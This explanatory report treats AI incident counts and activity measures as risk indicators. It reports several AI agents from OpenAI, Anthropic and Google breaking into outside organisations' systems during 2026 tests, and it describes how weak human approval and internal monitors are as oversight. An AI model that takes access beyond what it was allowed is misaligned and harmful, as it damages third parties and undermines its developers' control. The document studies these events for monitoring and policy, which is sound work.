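Self-driving cars allow a direct check on news-based counts. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report each year how many miles the cars drove autonomously. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025.

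The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two series also barely move together. Their monthly correlation was 0.123, so one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, so late news coverage can't explain the mismatch.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

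kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. Abraham and colleagues call their first phase "no evidenced occurrence" because an empty month in the database does not mean a month without harm.

The mismatch is partly a matter of definition. The official reports include minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that don't make the news, so even a database that held every serious crash and no minor ones would correlate weakly with those reports. The comparison shows that news coverage is a poor guide to the number of collisions, but not that the press misses fatal ones.

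The mileage reports make it possible to calculate incidents per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of recorded incidents stayed roughly level while the cars drove more, and incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect growing use rather than growing danger. But the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), since a trend at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. The incident counts also come from news reports, so the measured rate would fall if journalists lost interest in minor incidents.

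Abraham and colleagues have more confidence in experts who read the individual reports. Using the same database, Abraham and colleagues identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. All three reflect changes in how many cars were on the road. To interpret these turning points, they assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which rules out one of the main things a monitor would want to detect. They also knew how the industry had developed when they read the reports.

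Measuring exposure is harder still when people deliberately misuse AI, because attackers don't declare their attempts and nobody reports the failed ones. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on a code-sharing site, and found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022. Mengesha and colleagues examined deepfake scams and concluded that the evidence could not support any classification. That caution seems wiser, since a project's popularity doesn't show how many people use it for fraud.

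### How long incidents take to become public

In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests or research tasks. The delay between event and disclosure can be measured in four cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's incidents. For the Australian case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that a minister released to parliament, and its *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* covers the public announcement. The Google dates come from Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

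| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Developer's role became public | Delay from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for AI models (OpenAI agents) | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
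| Three companies (Google model) | May | Late July | 18 September | 110–140 days |

Of these organisations, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed the intrusion on its own. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents four days later, when it asked Hugging Face for help with a related problem (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In Anthropic's case, the two organisations the company managed to reach had noticed nothing. A count that depended on victims coming forward would have missed most of these events.

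The longest delay was usually the time before the developer knew about the incident. In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it emailed the Australian agency concerned, and 14 more before the government told the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". According to press coverage that Australian officials discussed, OpenAI later promised to publish incidents within six business days once they are "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Such a deadline limits only the delay after the company has found the incident.

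One disclosure can also prompt several others within a short time. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review of its own past runs. The incidents took place between April and July but were all disclosed between July and September. An analyst who counted them by publication date would wrongly see a sudden increase in late summer.

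Databases differ in how they date incidents. The entry under *Services Australia* in the AI Incident Database dates the Medicare case to 18 June, the day it happened in American time. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives the date 1 September for events that began in April.

The number of incidents can also overstate the number of separate faults. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic and Google cases, and both companies' models had internet access they should not have had. ETV Bharat reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar cases connected with the firm's tests. A database could reasonably count four companies' incidents, a larger number of affected organisations, or one recurring mistake. The recurring mistake matters most for preventing a repeat.

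Delays are probably longer than these four cases suggest, because the sample excludes incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. Google said it had not needed to announce its case because its safety checks had worked, and it confirmed the events only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an incident and its report.

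Analysts can correct recent counts if they know how long incidents usually take to become public. If 25% of incidents become public within three months and a monitor has recorded 10 from the last quarter, the best estimate for the quarter is 40. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. It works only if delays stay about the same, and a single wave of company reviews can change them suddenly.

Companies may have earlier evidence that never reaches a public count. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. These were near misses like those that refineries count. The EU's reporting duty may not have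 applied even to the attack, because Article 55 covers models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI says the main model involved was internal.

### What no incidents can prove

Some of the harms that people worry about most have not happened, so their count is zero. A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

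(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is 0.3% per trial.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs, making up three incidents, in which it entered real organisations' systems. If the same review had found no cases of some much worse event, the rate of that event could still be as high as 1 in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a billion similar tasks in a year would lead to about 21,000 such events. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without an event.

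The bound is also too low if anything went unnoticed. If staff would notice only one such event in ten, the upper limit becomes 30 / n. The bound applies to future use only if the trials resemble it. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products, so the rate in those runs may be much higher than in ordinary use. A new model may be more or less dangerous than the one the company tested, so strictly the count starts again from zero with each new model.

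For a catastrophe that could happen at most once a year, each year is one trial. After four years without one, the upper bound on the annual risk is 53%, and after twenty it would be 14%. These figures come from the full equation because the 3 / n shortcut is inaccurate with so few trials. Like a refinery's quiet years, such a record is weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger, since a risk of zero would produce the same record.

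Small counts remain ambiguous even after incidents begin. If a severe kind of incident happens three times a year on average, about 8% of years will have six or more by chance. A company or regulator that waited for statistically clear evidence that the rate had doubled might see several more severe incidents first.

### Finding failures that nobody expected

A measure of activity covers only what someone has already decided to count. A single well-described incident may be enough to expose a kind of failure for which nobody had a category. Anthropic's logs already contained its three incidents, the earliest for about three months, but the company had not searched for them. After OpenAI's announcement, it knew what to look for and found all three within two days. OpenAI said its own review covered billions of past runs.

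The description of how the Hugging Face attack had come about helped with this discovery, because other companies could compare it with their own records. The number of incidents did not help. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm, because an analyst has to define a harm before counting it. Someone first has to read the individual reports, including those that fit no existing question.

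Incident reports reveal new failures best when the harm is sudden and someone can connect it with a particular system. Many gradual harms have neither feature. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. No single applicant can prove the effect or afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the problem. To find such harm, researchers need surveys of the people affected or data from the companies that run the systems.

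## What can counts of AI deployments and delegated actions show?

Counts of AI deployments show how many people and firms use AI, but hardly anything about what they let it do. Counts of delegated actions, the steps an AI agent takes in outside systems on someone's behalf, measure something closer to the harm. One such count suggests that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Public counts of both kinds largely leave out what developers do with AI inside their own companies, where several of the incidents of 2026 began.

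### Users and firms

ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. About one in five American firms used AI in 2026, according to a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Both figures are input indicators, because more use gives AI systems more chances to do harm.

Each user or firm counts once, whatever the AI does for them. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week is a weekly user, and so is someone who runs an agent all day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm whose agent pays its bills each count as one firm using AI, but the risks differ a great deal. If the chatbot gives a wrong account number, an employee still has to enter it and may notice the mistake. An agent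 with access to the firm's bank account can send the money at once.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms use AI, all of them only as a chatbot. A year later 220 firms use it, and 60 of those have given an agent access to payments. The share of firms using AI has risen only from 20% to 22%, but AI systems can now move money at 60 firms, up from none. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, point out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful decision to them, and that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks don't yet exist.

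The share of firms that report using AI also depends on how the question is worded. In late 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from about a tenth to about a sixth, although few firms can have changed how they used AI in the weeks around the switch.

Deployment counts are the right measure of how far a fault in a shared AI model could spread. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that many agents run on the same underlying model, so a fault in that model reaches every agent built on it. A monitor therefore needs to know how many systems depend on each model, even if each system does little.

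### From users to actions

The number of delegated actions in a week is

actions = users × prompts per user × actions per prompt.

A user count doesn't show how many actions people delegate to AI. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, or roughly 40 actions. People who seemed to know little about the task got about five actions per prompt, and experts got about twelve. If novices write 80% of prompts and experts write 20%, the average is 6.4 actions per prompt. If each group writes half, the average is 8.5, which is about a third more actions from the same number of users and prompts.

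The kind of action also changes. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying a program, rose from 14% to 21%. Tests often catch a mistake in repaired code before anyone uses the program, but a mistake on a running system may reach customers at once. Two months with the same number of actions can therefore carry different risks. These figures also leave out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

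### What agents' tools let them do

An agent acts through tools, which are functions a model can call, such as one that searches a website or sends an email. Most large developers support a common standard for tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP servers are small programs that each offer one or more tools. Programmers publish these servers on public websites, so outsiders can count them. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 73,338 possible servers, kept 19,388 after checking them, and found that those 19,388 offered 177,436 tools. Stein then used a language model to sort the tools by what they let an agent do.

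| Class | What the tool does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads or fetches data | Internet search, access to a database |
| Reasoning | Analyses data or makes plans | Calculators, simulations |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Editing files, sending emails, transferring cryptocurrency |

Fourteen people with advanced degrees each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Errors of that size make the exact shares less certain, but they are unlikely to have produced a rise from 27% to 65%.

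That rise is in action tools' share of downloads. Action tools are only 36% of the tools programmers have published, while about half are perception tools, so people install action tools far more often than their number would suggest. The share also doesn't measure the number of downloads. Monthly downloads of MCP servers grew about 175-fold, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, while action tools' share grew 2.4-fold over the whole period. Most of the growth in downloads of action tools came from the growing popularity of agents' tools in general, and downloads of tools that only read data also grew enormously.

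Download counts measure how often a server is installed, not how often it is used. Someone who installs a server once may use it thousands of times, while an automated system may install it on every new virtual machine and use it once. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections inside chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. They also count one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with nine action tools and one perception tool counts as 90% action, even if agents use it only to read.

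Smithery, a website that records actual use of the servers it offers, provides a partial check on the download figures. Software and IT tools made up 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads. The download figures therefore overrepresent programmers, but not by enough to change the overall picture. Nobody has made the same check on the split between reading and acting, which matters more for judging risk.

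A growing count needs a comparison. For example, the number of public servers with tools for making payments rose 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from 47 to 1,578, while the number of public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold, from 4,888 to about 177,000. The number of agents able to spend money may well have grown quickly, but payments do not seem to have taken a larger share of what programmers were building. The 34-fold rise still matters to a financial regulator, who cares about the total amount of money that agents could move.

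Published tools can also be an early sign of wider use. A programmer put an unofficial tool for Google Calendar on a public site in December 2024. Anthropic added its own version to its chatbot four months later, and OpenAI did so after eight months. Stein picked this single case with hindsight. To judge how reliable the sign is, we would have to count the published tools that never reached a mass product, and there are probably a great many.

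Two trends are making the classes less useful. Much of the growth is in general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, whose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Unlike a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, a browser tool has many possible uses, such as reading the news, buying a car or deleting an account. Agents are also helping to write tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start making their own tools as they need them, because those tools would never appear on a public site.

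### How often is a person involved?

Companies that run AI models can count the tool calls their models make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to its models. Claude, the company's AI model, judged each call from the surrounding text. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

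The 73% is an upper limit. When staff checked a sample by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled calls as having involvement when they had none. At least 27% of the calls therefore had nobody involved, as far as the records show, although a customer's staff may have reviewed the results later.

The 0.8% sounds small because it is a rate per call. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a session of 40 calls would be 1 − 0.992⁴⁰, or about 27%. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer sessions would contain one. At the same rate, a billion calls would include eight million irreversible ones, and that total would keep rising if use grew faster than the rate fell.

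The average share of calls that involve a person depends on the mix of work. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. If all tasks were of these two kinds, an average of 73% would mean that 30% of calls were on simple tasks. If that share then fell to 10%, the average would drop to 69% even if people supervised each kind of task as closely as before.

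Having a person involved also doesn't mean that person would stop a bad action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

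Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, people who approve nearly every action can't be stopping many. If refusals were equally rare across the 73% of calls with a person involved, people would stop only about one dangerous action in ten.

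### Why the longest turns became shorter

Claude Code users can let the agent act without asking for approval each time. According to Anthropic, new users did this throughout about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops for any reason.

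Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed, although the rise in automatic approval alone would look like a loss of oversight. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect which users remain in the sample. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

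The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the distribution. It also suggests that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

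The 99.9th percentile of turn length can fall while the number of long turns grows. Suppose experienced users make a million turns a week, and 1,500 of them last more than 40 minutes. That is 0.15% of turns, so the 99.9th percentile is above 40 minutes. New users then add another million turns a week, of which only 100 are that long. There are now 1,600 long turns in two million, or 0.08%, so the 99.9th percentile has dropped below 40 minutes. An analyst who followed only this figure might conclude that people had become more cautious, although agents were working unattended for long periods more often than before and experienced users had not changed their behavior.

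The remedy is to follow the same group of users over time and report the number of long turns along with the percentile. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent does, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and an agent that divides its work among several others can do more in the same time.

A product change can make earlier and later counts incomparable. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, so the user no longer approves each one. The share of sessions without manual approval must have jumped then, whether or not users had come to trust the agent more. These sessions also differ from those in which nothing checks the agent. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions in June 2026 began in a mode that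 skips permission checks. A useful measure would therefore have to separate human approval, automatic approval and no approval.

### How much AI research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also measured delegation inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and that the company will publish such measures regularly. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and reached 26% in August.

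The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that at level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5.

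The share of tasks above a cut-off can rise much faster than the scores themselves. Suppose the company scored 100 tasks from 0 to 100 for how much of the work the AI does, and counted a task as "led" from 70 upwards. If 25 tasks score between 65 and 69, raising every score by 5 points adds 25 percentage points to the index. Claude's role in AI research certainly grew between February and August, but not necessarily by as much as the index, which rose 26-fold.

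Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A newer model might judge the same records differently, which would change the index even if the work had stayed the same. The company could test for this by having the new model rate the old records again and having people rate a sample. Rating errors would not necessarily overstate automation. In the February study, Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, which would make an automation index too low.

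Records of work are still better evidence than people's impressions of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording of the questions and their lack of detail, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the report had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research long before fully automating it.

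In November 2026 METR published its own estimate of that acceleration. Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times that of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the gain to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

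These numbers differ so much because they measure different stages of the same process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Checking the code has not become eight times faster, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is now the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that don't speed up limit the gain for the whole project. If writing code took half of a project's time and became eight times faster, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so it would finish only 1.8 times as fast. A measure of delegated work can therefore rise steeply while the pace of AI progress rises much less.

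The 1.9 figure is also hard for others to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because it might help competitors go faster, and METR accepted that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than usual. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot". METR adds that the test results may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to verify. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison.

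### What public counts leave out

The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models happened during tests, training runs or research tasks that the companies or their contractors conducted. The table shows how much of this work each activity measure covers.

| Measure | Latest value | Coverage of developers' internal work |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | About 850 million (December 2025) | None |
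| American firms using AI | About one in five (2026) | Each developer counts as one firm |
| Action tools as a share of MCP downloads | 65% (February 2026) | Only when staff install public tools |
| Customers' tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% (late 2025 to early 2026) | None by design, though some calls were tests |
| Public code changes by Claude Code on GitHub | 4.5% of the total (2026) | Only code that developers publish |
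| AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | One developer's research work |

Even the measures of outside activity cover only part of it. The Next Web estimates that Claude Code makes 2.6 million public changes a week on GitHub, the largest site for storing code. If that is 4.5% of the public total, the total is about 58 million. GitHub handles 275 million changes a week in total, so if the figures refer to the same period, about four fifths of all changes are in private projects that outsiders can't count.

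Anthropic's September publication gives a rare view of activity inside an AI developer. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A survey that asked firms whether they use AI agents would count all of these agents as a single "yes".

An automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them, or over 20,000. Another system examines records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people. The number of blocked actions also depends on how strict the monitor is, since a stricter one would block more even if the agents tried to do the same things.

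Internal use deserves separate attention because companies test new models on their own systems before releasing them. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had not been released. A count that starts at public release misses some of the riskiest work. Developers also control what they publish about that work, and the August figures cover only one company, which chose to release them.

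### Did activity rise before the incidents?

The known incidents of this kind took place between April and July 2026. Nearly all the measures that cover the preceding months were rising. Downloads of agents' tools had been growing for more than a year, action tools made up an increasing share of them, and Claude Code users were giving the agent more valuable tasks. But the longest turns had begun to get shorter in January. None of these measures covers the test runs in which models reached outside systems, so a rise in them can't show that such runs had become more frequent or more dangerous.

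The research index is closer to where the incidents happened, but it became public on 17 September, after most of them were already known. Its February and August values alone don't show whether Claude's share of the work had already risen by April. The number of agents on the internal platform would be a better test if Anthropic had published it for the spring as well as August.

If a developer did publish such a number every month, a rise in the month before an incident would prove very little. A number that rises in 15 months out of 16 will almost always have risen before any event, including unrelated ones. The rule used earlier for the credit gap shows how little a rise changes the estimated chance of an incident. Suppose one month in ten comes shortly before an incident, and the number rose in all of those months and in 94% of the others. The chance of an incident after a rise is then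 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.94), or 10.6%, compared with 10% without any information.

A useful signal would have to be unusual, such as a rise much faster than the normal trend, and appear more often before incidents than at other times. Researchers on banking crises could compare dozens of crises with decades of quiet years. For AI developers there is only one cluster of four incidents, and several came from the same outside firm's tests, so they are closer to one event than to four. Analysts would also need data on the months and companies without incidents to see how many alarms were false, but the public record contains almost no such data.

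Incidents also affect the activity count. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The pause would have lowered a count of OpenAI's internal activity. An analyst who compared activity with incidents disclosed in the same late-summer month might therefore find more incidents when activity was lower.

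If incidents did not rise, that would prove just as little. Suppose a developer doubles its test runs from one quarter to the next while the risk per run stays the same, so that it can expect three incidents in the first quarter and six in the second. Activity drives the harm in this example, but chance alone would leave the second quarter with no more incidents than the first about one time in five. With so few incidents, comparing two quarters can't settle whether activity and harm are connected.

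The attack on Hugging Face is enough to show that AI systems can do harm before they are in public use, so deployment counts don't cover every case. A single counterexample can show that an indicator misses part of what drives a hazard, but showing that the indicator gives reliable warning takes many incidents and many months without one.

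## At what level should a measure of AI activity trigger action?

A measure of AI activity should trigger action at the level where the harm prevented is worth more than the action costs. Finding that level requires an estimate of how much harm each unit of activity does, and nobody has a good one for most AI systems. Without one, lawmakers in the European Union and California have attached fairly inexpensive duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance. Some developers have also set their own triggers, based on how much AI speeds up their research.

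### Training compute in EU and Californian law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The EU then classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes any later fine-tuning in the total. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would pass the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

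| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| First duty | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | Publish a report on a new model by the time of its release |
| Further duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
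| Changing the threshold | The Commission can amend it | A state department must recommend any changes by January 2027 and every year after that |

*Article 55* sets out the EU's further duties. They include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Neither threshold requires a developer to stop training or withhold a model. In the EU, crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a developer to argue against that presumption, and allows the Commission to classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

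Both laws can apply before a model is finished. The EU's two-week period starts when a developer knows that its model will reach the threshold, and California's definition covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use that much compute. SB 53 also covers some of the internal work that deployment counts leave out. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

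### How well does compute stand in for risk?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why compute thresholds are popular. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. The report also gives three weaknesses and advises against using compute alone. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and more efficient training methods make any fixed threshold out of date. Compute also doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

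Efficiency gains can undermine a compute threshold within a few years. Suppose that better methods halve every year the compute needed for a given level of ability. Matching a model that needed just over 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would then take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028, well below California's threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to "effective compute", which accounts for such gains. Better data and new model designs can also raise ability without more compute.

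The choice of level depends on whether lawmakers want to cover today's models or only future ones. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* put the most advanced models at about 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have been the most cautious choice but might have burdened developers of harmless models, while 10²⁶ would have applied only to models whose abilities were hard to predict. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* noted at about the same time that no known models had crossed 10²⁶, so California's threshold would have covered none of them.

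Researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds are too flawed to use. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some support them if governments design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them alongside measures closer to the harm. The paper adds that data on how people use a released model can measure risk well but may be hard to get. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes looking beyond training compute to inference compute, the computation used to run a model, and to how far agents operate without human involvement.

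The best defence of compute thresholds depends on what they trigger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that a rule restricting a model's release would need careful analysis of costs and benefits. But registering a model with the government is a small burden, and it lets officials know who is building the most powerful systems. Until agencies can evaluate the risks themselves, the paper argues, compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies. This fits the cost-loss rule used earlier for the credit gap, under which a weak signal justifies only actions that impose little burden. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which models to examine, but a poor one for deciding which to ban.

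Tracking compute can also miss changes in how fast AI improves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A regulator who tracked only compute would have had no sign of the acceleration.

### A doubling in the pace of research

Developers' own triggers come closer to that kind of change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes those in force early in 2026. Anthropic's trigger was two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, compressed into one. OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement was a model that, compared with 2024, helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommended high security for models that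 could significantly accelerate AI development.

Anthropic has revised its trigger more than once. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records an earlier split into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and the other for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update. The system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September refers to a sustained doubling of the pace of development that is attributable to AI.

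To apply that test, Anthropic needs to know the present pace, the earlier pace, how long the increase has lasted and how much of it AI caused. AI's share matters a great deal. METR put the pace at 1.9 times the old one and attributed most of the gain to AI. If AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one, which is further from a doubling than the overall increase.

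The baseline matters as much. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress in the year and a half before it, while Anthropic's trigger in early 2026 used 2018–2024 as its baseline. If the right baseline were 20% faster than METR's, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

The estimate is also too uncertain to settle whether the pace has doubled. METR's 95% interval for the overall pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is at least 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the chance that AI alone has doubled the pace is about 14%. A company that acts only once someone has demonstrated a doubling would wait, but one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would already have acted. By the cost-loss rule, a 14% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than 14% of the loss it would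 avoid.

Anthropic's published position changed quickly during 2026.

| Date | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July | System card for Claude Opus 5 | The model does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| 1 September | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The model accelerates research in line with current trends |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal measures do not show a sustained doubling caused by AI |
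| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the company's share prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

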